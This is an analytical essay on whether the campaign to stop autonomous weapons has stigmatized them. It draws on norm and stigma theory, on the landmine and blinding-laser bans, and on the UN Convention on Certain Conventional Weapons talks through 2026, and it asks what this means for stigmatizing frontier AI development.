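# The campaign against killer robots as a test of whether AI can be stigmatized

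## What is an autonomous weapon, and what would it mean for one to be stigmatized?

An autonomous weapon system uses sensor data to select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Since 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now simply Stop Killer Robots), has pressed governments for binding rules against such weapons. The campaigners call them "killer robots" partly to make them as shameful as poison gas or landmines. Governments discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose decisions need consensus and which has 128 parties, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). At their review conference in November 2026, the parties gave a group of experts two more years to develop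 an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

We need to define "autonomous weapon" and "stigma" before we can judge how far thirteen years of campaigning have stigmatized these weapons, and whether something similar could happen to the race to build more powerful AI.

### Which weapons are autonomous

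The Israeli Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The crew choose the kind of target and the area, then launch it. A receiver picks up radar emissions, and software compares them with stored signatures of air-defence radars. When one matches, the Harpy dives on the source without anyone approving that particular strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (A News, 2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

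Other weapons detect other signatures. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the laws of war, describes weapons whose sensors detect heat, movement, shape or speed and which compare the readings with a "target profile", according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. Weapons can do this without modern AI. The Harpy has been in service since the 1990s, and the American Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, a cluster bomb, scatters submunitions that detect the heat of vehicles with an infrared sensor. AI widens the range of things a weapon can recognise and can make its behaviour harder to predict.

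A remotely piloted drone differs from an autonomous weapon because its operator watches a video feed, chooses the target and gives the order to strike, even if software helps with navigation. Military writers describe the difference in terms of a control "loop". A human in the loop authorises each attack, a human on the loop supervises and can override the weapon, and a human out of the loop does neither once the weapon is running. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, classes the Harpy as "out of the loop" and the Switchblade, an American loitering munition, as "in the loop", but it lists both as existing autonomous weapons, which suggests that even specialists use the term loosely.

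Decision-support systems, which propose targets or attacks to a human who formally makes the decision, are harder to distinguish from autonomous weapons. Journalists reported that the Israeli army used two of them in Gaza, Lavender and The Gospel, to generate lists of people and pick out objectives. Prompt Media warns against automatically confusing the two programs with autonomous weapons, and by definition it is right, because a human formally decides whether to attack. But how much that person contributes can vary. Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, cite a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey on which a human may deliberate over a specific target, choose from a program's list, or have only a limited time to veto the program's choice. An officer who approves every name in a few seconds formally makes each decision but exercises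 little judgment. This is awkward for a campaign that relies on shame, because an army can gain much of the speed of automation and still truthfully say that a human decided.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017, agreed by consensus on the most recent official wording on 4 September 2026. The wording covers weapons and technological components that can together identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari examines it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

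Most of the difficulty lies in the word "selecting", which the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) treats as the core of the definition. The user of any weapon chooses a target in some sense, if only by describing it. An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), had already settled that a weapon can still be autonomous when a human sets the parameters of the target. Before the final text went to adoption, the Chair made a finer distinction, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A system counts as autonomous if personnel have only named a class of targets and the system determines which members of it to attack. It is a separate case if the personnel have themselves identified a particular group of targets, such as one formation of vehicles. By this test, the Harpy counts as autonomous. The Chair added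 that the test depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed for, so a drone that its owners always fly by hand would seem to count too if it could select and attack targets on its own.

Sari thinks the wording leaves a lot open. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded, for example, a military weather station that supplies a missile battery with data it doesn't need. "Operating together" is looser. In a network, one sensor might spot a possible target, a program elsewhere validate it, and the nearest launcher fire. The "weapon" may then be a different set of machines each time, and software that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare could fall under the definition because it might feed into an attack. The line between an autonomous weapon and decision support is less clear in such a network than it is for a Harpy.

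A News reports that Stop Killer Robots wants a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrictions on the others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the reasoning. A radar, tank or warship is a military object by nature, so a weapon that targets one is unlikely to hit something civilian. But a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the time of the strike. The risk is greater still with people, because a fighter who is wounded or trying to surrender is protected by law and may look to a sensor much like one who is not. On this view, a Harpy used against radars would be regulated, while a similar machine programmed to target human silhouettes would be banned. The legal distinction is sensible, but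 it means the stigma would have to attach to some autonomous weapons and not to others that may look identical from outside.

### How a weapon becomes shameful

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the idea of stigma its modern form in *Stigma* (1963). He describes a stigma as a mark that discredits its bearer in the eyes of others, who see the mark before they see the person. Stigma depends on the audience, since the same attribute can ruin someone's standing in one group and go unremarked in another. Applied to weapons, stigma is a shared judgment that owning, making or using a weapon discredits whoever does so, however useful the weapon is. This differs from dropping a weapon because it is useless, which armies often do without feeling any shame about having had it.

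Poison gas is the standard case of a stigmatized weapon. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Richard Price asked why gas became illegitimate when high explosive and flame also kill horribly. Armies had used gas on a large scale in the First World War and kept stockpiling it afterward, so the taboo can't be explained by gas being useless. Price found much of the answer in diplomatic history. States renounced asphyxiating shells at The Hague in 1899, before any army had made serious use of them, and over the following decades using gas came to mark a state as uncivilized.

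Nina Tannenwald made a related argument about nuclear weapons, first in a 1999 article and then in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She compared American decisions about using them in 1945 and in the Korean, Vietnam and 1991 Gulf wars. Fear of retaliation could not fully explain the restraint after 1945, because some of the opponents had no nuclear weapons. She argued that, over the decades, American leaders moved from calculating whether a nuclear strike would be advantageous to treating it as something a country like theirs did not do. The taboo she described covers the use of nuclear weapons but not their possession, which still brings rank and influence.

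How does such a judgment spread? Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed the usual model in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). A norm is a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind ought to behave, whether or not anyone has written it into law, and in their account it passes through three stages:

- **Emergence.** Committed people and organisations, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade a first group of states.
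- **Cascade.** After a tipping point, other states join largely because they care about their standing among their peers. The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have adopted the norm.
- **Internalization.** States conform without debating it, and a proposal to break the norm sounds bizarre.

In the model, some states are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A ban on a weapon has not reached the tipping point if its only supporters are countries that neither make nor want the weapon. The ICRC, as A News reports, counts 163 states behind a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, far more than a third of the world's states, but the conference in Geneva still gave no mandate to negotiate one. Bode and Huelss raise the more basic objection that norms do not come only from open debate, and that what armed forces develop, test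 and use can also set the standard for what counts as appropriate.

States under a stigma do not always reform. Adler-Nissen's *Stigma Management in International Relations* (2014) distinguishes three responses. A state may recognise the stigma, accept its judges' standards and try to rise above its past, as Germany did. It may reject the stigma and deny that its conduct was deviant, as Austria did. Or it may turn the stigma into a source of pride, as Cuba did when it claimed to be better than its accusers. Because states disagree about what conduct is normal, shaming can even backfire on the accuser. *When Stigmatization Fails* examines Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014. Isolation and sanctions did not deter the invasion of 2022. The study attributes this mainly to weak stigma, since too few states kept up the condemnation and Russia lost too little status and money, and to a lesser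 extent to Russia's counter-accusations.

Arguments about killer robots often conflate stigma on states, which Adler-Nissen studies, with stigma on a weapon, which Price studies. When a Human Rights Watch official complains in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that some states have been "weaponizing" the consensus rule, the official is criticizing how those states negotiate. A holdout state, one that refuses a rule most others want, could face that criticism for years while its weapons remained respectable. Everyone could also deplore a weapon without any government suffering consequences for blocking a treaty on it.

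Turkey's statement at the GGE's session in September 2026 is a small example of how a state can decline both kinds. According to the same United Nations transcript, its delegate welcomed the agreed text, repeated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument, and asked that nothing in it affect "legitimate research, development and industrial activities". In Adler-Nissen's terms this looks like rejection. The delegate showed no visible embarrassment and asked for the statement to go on the record.

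### Five signs

None of these authors offers a checklist for deciding how stigmatized a weapon is. The sections that follow use one of their own, put together from this literature:

1. States disown the thing in words.
2. The public condemns it even when told that it works.
3. Experts and firms refuse to work on it, at a cost to themselves.
4. Users hide, deny or excuse its use.
5. Governments forgo it when it would be useful.

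The signs are ordered roughly by how much people must give up. A vote for a resolution commits a government to very little, especially one that has no such weapon and no plan to buy it. Survey respondents give up nothing, though the condition in the second sign makes their answers more informative, since people who condemn a weapon only because they expect it to malfunction may change their minds when it improves. Refusal by experts and firms is stronger evidence if somebody gives up a contract or a job. A signature from a researcher whom no arms company would have approached is closer to the first sign than to the third.

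The history of gas shows that the signs of stigma don't always appear together. Italy ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war, and then used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Its ratification would have satisfied the first sign, but its later conduct is more informative. Italy tried to conceal the gas and, when that failed, defended it as reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. Iraq in the 1980s and Syria after 2013 also denied accusations of gas attacks. A government that lies about a weapon shows that it fears others' judgment, a fear that isn't evident when a government displays the same weapon at a trade fair.

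The fifth sign is the strongest because the norm has to outweigh a real military advantage. In the Second World War, the main powers in Europe held large stocks of gas and did not use them on the battlefield. Fear of retaliation explains much of that, and perhaps most. It explains less of the American restraint in the Pacific, where planners considered using gas against dug-in Japanese garrisons and Japan had little ability to reply in kind. Poor preparation and worry about other fronts also played a part there, and historians still disagree about how much each factor mattered. Restraint is a sign of stigma only where the weapon was available, it would have helped, and nothing else would have been enough to prevent its use, and few cases meet all three conditions.

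Autonomous use is harder to verify than the use of gas, which leaves residues that a laboratory can identify. Autonomy depends on what software did in the last seconds or minutes before an explosion, and according to a News article, public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in a given attack. A government may therefore be silent about autonomous use because it is ashamed, because it is keeping ordinary military secrets, or because no such use occurred. The fourth sign is most informative when a government had something to boast about and chose to hide it.

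The campaign against killer robots is the longest-running organised attempt to stigmatize a use of AI, and it has produced a record of votes, surveys, resignations, contracts and battlefield reports. That is the main reason to apply this yardstick to it and then carry the result over to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building better ones). The campaigners also appear to have had the easier task. They had a frightening name, a UN forum and a body of law that already forbids indiscriminate killing, and they were objecting to machines built to kill, whereas frontier models also write software and help with research. If they have struggled to stigmatize autonomous weapons, that is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stigmatize frontier models. The inference is not certain, though, because a state that fields an autonomous weapon expects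 the danger to fall mainly on its enemies, while people who warn about frontier AI say the danger falls on its builders as well.

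## How did the campaign try to make these weapons shameful, and did the landmine method fit them?

Many of the people who ran the campaign against killer robots had already helped to ban other weapons, and they used the same method again. But the first warnings came from academics. In 2009 a few roboticists, philosophers and physicists founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), and for several years they mostly tried to persuade other experts. *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020), which compares three disarmament campaigns, dates the political breakthrough to 2012 and 2013, when Human Rights Watch took up the issue.

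Human Rights Watch and the ICRC are what scholars of advocacy call gatekeepers, established organisations whose choice of causes largely determines which ones other groups and diplomats take seriously. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that reviewed the forerunners of autonomous weapons and made a legal case for banning autonomous weapons in advance. A group of NGOs had formed the campaign's coalition in October 2012 and launched it publicly in April 2013. Robohub's *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013) carried a photograph from the launch showing both wings of the movement, with Noel Sharkey of ICRAC alongside Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines.

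The coalition had 160 member organisations in 66 countries by May 2020, and 301 in 76 countries by the end of 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. It is a small operation for its reach. In the last five months of 2025, its first as an independent Swiss association, it took in about 1.2 million francs and spent the most on media and communications.

The campaign has close ties to the older campaigns. Human Rights Watch, which chairs the landmine campaign and worked for the ban on blinding lasers, coordinated the coalition until 2021, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. Mines Action Canada managed the coalition's money and staff until 2025. It also produced the manual for local activists, *Campaigners Kit* (Hunt, 2020), which covers the basics of press work and online campaigning.

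### The campaigners' tools

The campaigners have openly sought to stigmatize autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists "building stigma on autonomous weapons systems" as a line of work, alongside lobbying and research.

The campaign began with the name "killer robots", which squeezes a complicated objection into two words and which newspapers like. Rosert and Sauer call it a double-edged sword, because it conveys a threat to human existence but also sounds like science fiction. Opponents of a ban could then say that such weapons did not exist and that talks about them were premature. The name also probably won the campaign more attention than agreement. In a survey experiment reported on Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, 500 Americans answered questions about "autonomous weapons" and another 500 about "killer robots". Their answers barely differed,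 and most people in both groups were opposed.

The film *Slaughterbots* followed in 2017. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that shares the coalition's goals but does not belong to it, made the film with advice from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In it, a salesman demonstrates to an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of these drones later kill politicians and students. The film gave campaigners images of victims when they had no real ones. It also shifted the focus somewhat, from armies that might break the laws of war to cheap assassination by anyone who can buy the drones.

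A third tool was to tie the new weapon to ones people already condemned, which Richard Price calls "grafting". Landmine campaigners grafted their cause onto revulsion against poison gas, and opponents of cluster munitions later called those weapons "de facto landmines". *When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) gives similar examples for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch compared them with blinding lasers, and the Future of Life Institute called them a new class of weapon of mass destruction.

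The campaigners also recruited people and bodies with more authority than they had. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told a technology conference in 2018 that machines with the power to take human lives were "politically unacceptable" and "morally repugnant". The European Parliament, the Holy See and more than twenty Nobel Peace laureates sided with the campaign, and thousands of AI researchers signed open letters. The coalition has since turned to investors too, launching a statement for them in 2025 with the fund manager Etica Funds.

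Finally, the campaigners named the states they saw as obstacles to a ban. Wareham (2018), who coordinated the coalition at the time, listed the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom as still investing in such weapons. The coalition published tables of each country's position, and in March 2019 it headed a news release "Minority of states delay effort to ban killer robots". The same release claimed, optimistically, that a stigma was "already becoming attached" to the removal of human control. The landmine campaign had also published lists of friends and opponents, but by then some governments had restricted mines at home, starting with Belgium's national ban, which made the others look slow to act. The campaigners against killer robots mostly had only government statements to list.

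### From indiscriminate killing to digital dehumanisation

At first the campaign took its main argument from the campaign against landmines. Campaigners said a machine could not tell a civilian from a soldier or weigh the harm to bystanders against the military gain, so autonomous weapons would kill indiscriminately. This tied the issue to law that every army already claims to follow, but engineers might fix the problem. Supporters of the weapons were soon arguing that a good sensor would make fewer mistakes than a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier, and if they are right, an objection based on mistakes becomes an argument for the weapons.

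The other argument, about dignity, was that a machine that kills people because sensor data match a profile treats them as objects, even when it hits the right person. Scholars such as Peter Asaro of ICRAC had made this case before the launch, and it gradually became more prominent. Stop Killer Robots (2021) described autonomous killing as the ultimate form of "digital dehumanisation", the coalition's phrase for reducing people to data and acting on it. It asked states to prohibit every system that uses sensors to target people. Human Rights Watch published a report in 2025, covered by Common Dreams, that examined the weapons under six principles of human rights law. Human rights law also governs policing and border control, so the objection now extended beyond the battlefield.

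The dignity argument has the great advantage that better engineering cannot refute it. But people who accept it must see a moral difference between death by algorithm and death by an artillery shell fired at a grid square, when the gunner knew nothing about the victim either. Campaigners reply that a person at least judged the shell to be justified and can answer for it, and that the wrong in death by algorithm is that nobody made that judgment. This is a philosophical claim, and campaigners can't show that wrong in a photograph of the wounded.

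The demand changed along with the argument. In April 2013 the coalition wanted a comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using "fully autonomous weapons". The word "fully" left a loophole. In 2018 Russia proposed defining such weapons as ones that work "without any participation of an operator", which would exclude almost anything an army is likely to buy. The coalition increasingly dropped the word, and in a 2019 paper on the elements of a treaty it began asking for a positive duty to keep humans in control. Stop Killer Robots' *80th session of the United Nations General Assembly, First Committee Statement* (2025) called for a treaty to "prohibit and regulate". Inter Press Service reported that more than 120 states supported this two-tier approach.

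More governments can accept this position than could accept a ban, since many of them already own air-defence guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. That probably improves the chances of a treaty. But the position is harder to put into a slogan. "Ban landmines" described the whole landmine treaty, whereas "stop killer robots" now describes only the prohibitions, which are half of what the coalition wants. The position probably also weakens the stigma, because a defence ministry could sincerely endorse it and go on buying drones that hunt radars by themselves.

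In 2025, under a new executive director, the coalition widened its mandate again to include decision-support systems and other AI-enabled targeting. Governments had already been widening their own discussions. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, dates that shift to 2023 and connects the focus on decision support with reports from Gaza and Ukraine. The new director, Nicole van Rooijen, who had come from the ICRC, writes of a "pipeline of harm" that begins when somebody collects personal data without consent and ends when an algorithm picks out a person to attack.

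Widening the campaign beyond autonomous weapons lets it reach the officer who rubber-stamps a program's list. But a pipeline that starts with data collection also includes police forces, phone companies and ordinary software firms, and it is hard to see how one stigma could cover them all.

### How two earlier bans succeeded

Rosert and Sauer tested whether the landmine method suited killer robots by comparing the campaign with two that succeeded, against blinding laser weapons (banned in 1995) and anti-personnel landmines (banned in 1997). In each case they looked at how campaigners described the problem, whom they mobilised and where the negotiations took place.

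The laser ban is the closer precedent, because states agreed to it under the CCW and did so before armies had put the weapons into regular battlefield use. Armed forces in roughly thirty countries had taken an interest in lasers since the 1960s. They used them to measure distances and guide munitions, but a laser that can burn out a tank's optical sensors can also blind its crew. When diplomats first discussed the matter in the 1970s, they classed lasers as "future weapons" and made no progress on them, while napalm was already in use.

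Sweden and Switzerland revived the idea of banning blinding laser weapons in 1986, and the ICRC adopted it in 1989. The ICRC held four meetings of technical, medical, psychological and legal experts between 1989 and 1991, and used the findings to persuade governments in private rather than shame anyone. Its case was easy to grasp because the blindness would be permanent, no prosthesis could help, and everybody can imagine losing their sight. Human Rights Watch added publicity by treating blinding as a human rights matter.

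The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding lasers but became one of its leading supporters after adopting a national policy against using them. France and Germany had proposed to outlaw deliberate blinding as a method of war. The Americans and the British preferred to outlaw only weapons designed to blind permanently, which left other military lasers alone, and the United States prevailed in a closed meeting. So the one time a great power changed sides in this forum, experts had persuaded it quietly and the treaty still allowed the lasers it used most, which is rather different from a government giving way to public shame.

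Stigmatizing landmines took much more public campaigning. Soldiers had thought mines barbarous and cowardly when they first appeared in the nineteenth century, but by the 1980s they were ordinary equipment that armies considered indispensable. Three aid and human rights groups with field experience started the movement, and in 1992 several organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which grew to more than a thousand member organisations. The ICRC and others gathered figures from field hospitals that showed how many people mines were maiming and where, and photographs of amputees showed some of the people behind those figures. Campaigners also tallied the losses from fields that nobody could farm and published studies arguing that mines had little effect on the outcome of wars. Princess Diana's involvement drew media coverage.

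The CCW's review conference of 1995 and 1996 produced only weak restrictions on mines. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited willing governments to negotiate a treaty outside the UN. In this "Ottawa process", only states that supported a ban had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority was enough for a decision. China, India and Russia stayed away. The United States attended and tried to weaken the text. After fourteen months the other participants signed a complete ban. Rosert and Sauer judge that the treaty almost ended the use, production and trade of these mines, and that even some non-members complied with it.

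### What autonomous weapons lacked

Some of the same conditions were present in the new case by 2020. The gatekeepers were on board, the coalition was large and expert, and its members were briefing diplomats constantly. The gaps lay in the weapon itself and in the diplomacy, as a comparison drawn from Rosert and Sauer makes plain:

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
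| Typical injury | Permanent blindness | Lost limbs | None of their own |
| Legal principle | No unnecessary suffering | Spare civilians | Human control, not yet a binding rule |
| Evidence of harm | Medical findings | Hospital data, photographs | No comparable data or images |
| Leading states | Sweden, France, later the United States | Canada, Belgium and others | No champion |
| Forum | CCW, by consensus | Outside the UN, with voting | CCW, by consensus |

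Several of these gaps arise because a landmine is a kind of object, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, switch on for part of a mission and switch off again. Stigma works best when there is a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons, and campaigners could not point to one. Existing law contained no such line either. A weapon that kills without human control might still comply with every rule of war in a particular attack, and "meaningful human control" was the campaigners' own standard, which states had not written into law.

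The campaign also had limited diplomatic support. Thirty CCW parties supported a ban in 2020, but most were from the Global South, and Austria was the only EU member among them. Canada and Norway, which had led efforts against landmines and cluster munitions, stayed fairly quiet. Rosert and Sauer therefore thought it would have been premature to move the talks out of the CCW, since too few influential governments would have followed.

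They proposed three changes:

1. Campaigners should argue from human dignity, and rely less on the claim that the weapons are indiscriminate.
2. They should ask for a duty to keep humans in control, in place of a ban on a category of weapons that nobody can define.
3. They should stay in the CCW and challenge its habit of deciding by consensus, which in Rosert and Sauer's reading the treaty does not strictly require.

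The coalition has since done the first and most of the second, though it kept a prohibition for some systems. It had begun both before the article appeared, so it wasn't simply taking advice. The third has not happened, and the parties still work by consensus. Support for negotiations has grown enormously since 2020, but there is still no mandate for a binding treaty. The forum may have been the main obstacle, but it is equally plausible that the main military powers would have refused under any rules, and a majority vote would not have bound them anyway.

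The comparison is also limited because both of the older cases are successes. It shows what successful campaigns had in common, but not that campaigns without those features fail. Rosert and Sauer concede that they cannot rank the conditions or say which combination would be enough. A failed campaign with vivid victims and a champion state would have been a useful fourth case.

### Did the campaigners overdraw the threat?

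Solovyeva and Hynek, two security scholars in Prague, are harsher. They think the campaign failed to get its ban because it raised the alarm too strongly and in too many voices. Security scholars use "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as an existential threat that justifies emergency measures. Solovyeva and Hynek use "over-securitization" to mean presenting it as far more urgent and important than an expert debate would support. They don't object to the campaign's ethical aims. They think strong stigmatization worked against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, but backfires with a weapon this complicated, which the public already knows from *The Terminator*.

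Solovyeva and Hynek describe two mechanisms. In the first, "hybridization", scientists, NGOs, journalists, officials and company founders join in and the original campaigners lose control of the message. They show this by comparing statements. Human Rights Watch's definition would include a drone that attacks only radars, while Amnesty International's required a human target. The Dutch peace organisation PAX wrote that killer robots did not exist yet, but another group of campaigners announced that they were "already here". Some speakers considered AI essential to the weapons, and others, including the ICRC, said it was not. Solovyeva and Hynek also think that researchers who became advocates gave up some of the impartiality that had made their word valuable.

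The second mechanism is grafting carried too far. Each new comparison gave opponents another way to dismiss the whole case. They could answer the parallel with blinding lasers by saying that autonomous weapons cause no particular kind of injury. If campaigners called them weapons of mass destruction, opponents could reply that, unlike nerve gas, they might spare civilians. Christopher Ford, an American official responsible for arms control, said in 2020 that anyone would oppose killer robots if the phrase meant Skynet, the murderous computer network in the Terminator films, but that the world was hardly on a slippery slope to that. Campaigners had tried to prevent the association. Sharkey disowned the Terminator at the campaign's launch in 2013, and Russell said he had "failed miserably" to stop journalists from using the picture. Solovyeva and Hynek accept that the press did most of the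 damage, though the campaign's own use of the term "killer robots" made such coverage somewhat predictable.

Their remedy is a calmer debate among experts, aimed at whatever minimum all sides can accept.

The evidence shows convincingly that the message was muddled and that opponents exploited this. Russia told the experts in 2017 that humanity's understanding of these weapons was still "rather approximate", and China asked in 2018 for a clear definition before anything else. But a government that does not want a treaty will use any available objection, and a study of public statements can't easily distinguish sincere objections from excuses.

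Later events offer a rough test. If confusion about definitions had been the main obstacle, the wording that the expert group agreed in September 2026 should have eased the way to a negotiating mandate, and it did not. (The test is only rough, since that wording still leaves a lot open.)

The landmine campaign also poses a problem for the theory. Like the campaign against killer robots, it spoke through hundreds of organisations and compared its target with weapons of mass destruction. By Rosert and Sauer's account, it even presented civilians as the most likely victims of mines "despite data to the contrary". It won even though it simplified and exaggerated. Solovyeva and Hynek would answer that the simplification did no harm because mines are simple objects. That may be right, but then most of the explanation lies in the complexity of the weapon and little in the supposed excess of stigma.

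They also treat "strong stigma" as something the campaign had already produced, citing the size of the coalition and the intensity of its rhetoric. Those are measures of effort, and a loud campaign can fail to create a stigma. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that campaigners tried to stigmatize autonomous weapons but the states that mattered felt no stigma.

### Failure as a step towards a treaty

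One reply from the campaign's defenders is that critics take for granted its largest success, getting governments to talk at all. According to Rosert and Sauer, governments agree almost unanimously that civil society put autonomous weapons on the UN's arms control agenda. That is a considerable achievement, given that the weapons have few known victims and some diplomats thought them imaginary. It belongs to what Finnemore and Sikkink call emergence, the first stage of a norm.

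The second reply is that failure in Geneva was part of the plan. The political scientist Charli Carpenter argued this in World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’ Has Just Been Cleared*, after the CCW's December 2021 review conference agreed on little more than further talks. Campaigners, she says, never expected to convert the states that hold a veto. They went to the CCW because the diplomats who deal with inhumane weapons gather there, so they could find allies, hear the counter-arguments and build informal relationships. Once the forum has visibly failed, the allies can leave and write their own treaty. Opponents of landmines did this after a failed review conference in 1996, as did opponents of cluster munitions after another in 2006.

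Carpenter draws on Margarita Petrova, who studies how such norms are built and regards stigmatizing the veto players as a key step. During a deadlock, governments that came to Geneva undecided see a few states block what most others want, and some of them become annoyed enough to negotiate elsewhere. The blocking states' objections then matter less, because a treaty made outside doesn't need their consent. In this account, obstruction is stigmatized first, and the weapon may become disreputable later, once a treaty exists.

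Carpenter gives several reasons why this campaign was slower than its predecessors. The pandemic kept diplomats and campaigners from getting to know each other in person. Activists disagreed about what was wrong with the weapons, which let reluctant states divide them. The harm was also still speculative. Earlier bans on weapons that had not yet done much damage had the backing of a great power, she notes. She credits Russia with that role on blinding lasers, while Rosert and Sauer emphasise Sweden, France and the change in the American position. On either account, the campaign against killer robots had no such backer.

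Her forecast has not held up well. She expected governments to meet about a treaty within five years, and said that when they met "it won't be in Geneva". The expert group met in Geneva again within months. The General Assembly did arrange consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, but these were informal and did not lead to a treaty conference. The next review conference, almost five years after the one she wrote about, kept the talks in Geneva. She had also called it indispensable for a government to host and pay for a separate process, as Canada and Norway had done, but no government willing to do so has yet appeared.

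The argument could still prove right, because resentment of the blocking states may be growing and another failure in 2028 might lead other governments to act on it. But the argument is hard to test if every failure counts as preparation. A fair test would be whether a state comes forward to champion a treaty after the current mandate expires. If none does after three review conferences, it would be more natural to conclude that governments value keeping the military powers in the negotiations more than having a treaty without them.

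### The model treaties under strain

The campaign cites the landmine and cluster munition bans as proof that a treaty can work without the great powers. Since 2025 that proof has looked weaker. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then gave notice that they were leaving the landmine treaty. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine also wanted to leave, but under the treaty a country's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is fighting a war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text has no provision for suspension.

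All six countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and all gave the same reason. Russia never joined the landmine treaty and has mined Ukraine on an enormous scale, and they did not want to face an invasion without a weapon that the invader would use freely. This undercuts the original campaign's argument in the 1990s that mines had little military value. As long as governments believed that, they had little to lose by giving mines up, so the stigma had not really had to outweigh a strong reason to use them. Once these six governments had such a reason, the stigma was not enough to stop them. They acted openly, but promised to go on protecting civilians as the laws of war require, which suggests that they still felt some need to justify themselves.

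The norm against landmines has survived, with more than 150 states still in the treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed and publicly regretted Finland's decision to leave. The Russian threat alone therefore doesn't explain which states left. Norway's long history of leadership on the ban apparently made it harder to leave.

The landmine precedent is still discouraging for the campaign against autonomous weapons, because few people ever doubted that these weapons were militarily useful. Campaigners could tell generals that mines were not worth having, but that argument is hard to make about a drone that keeps flying to its target after the enemy has jammed its radio link. Still, leaving the landmine treaty did not turn every government against humanitarian disarmament in general. In September 2025, two months after giving notice that it would leave, Finland was one of 42 states that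 declared themselves ready to move towards negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots. Poland and the three Baltic states, which also left the treaty, were not on the list.

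## What did thirteen years of UN talks produce?

Governments have had many chances to condemn autonomous weapons publicly. They have discussed the weapons in Geneva since 2014 and voted on them in New York every year since 2023. Public condemnation is the weakest of the five signs of stigma because it is easy to give, but a campaign that could not get even that would have little hope of achieving the other four.

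### Why one objection is enough

The CCW is a short framework treaty with separate protocols, each about one kind of weapon. A News lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among the subjects. States choose which protocols to accept, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the countries that joined it. Russia and the United States could refuse to join, but they have still been resisting negotiations, which suggests they expect such a treaty to cause them some trouble even if they never join it.

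Consensus in the CCW means that a decision passes when no party formally objects. Because nobody has to vote for a text, a reluctant government can more easily let it through and put its reservations on the record. But any one of the 128 parties can stop a decision, and the parties need consensus to adopt an agenda, to give the GGE a mandate, and to act on what the group reports. The mandate that ran until 2026, reproduced in UN (2025), also required the experts to work and adopt their report by consensus. Because a mandate fixes what the experts may do, a majority can't turn the meeting into a treaty negotiation if the mandate tells them to formulate "elements".

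A government that doesn't want to defend its position on the weapons can argue about procedure instead. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025), published by Reaching Critical Will, a feminist disarmament group that monitors the talks, describes how some states prevented substantial debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. It also reports that hardly anyone wanted to chair the 2026 review conference, and that the Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate a president. A Swiss diplomat, Julien Thöni, eventually took the job.

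### From expert meetings to a draft

The CCW parties held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, mostly to hear presentations and exchange views. At the end of 2016 their review conference created the GGE, and two years of sessions led to the eleven guiding principles of 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should also review the legality of new weapons and consider the risk that terrorists acquire them. Another principle advises against describing the technology in human terms, possibly in response to the name "killer robots". The principles are not binding and do not declare any weapon unacceptable, so a government could endorse all eleven and still buy weapons such as the Harpy.

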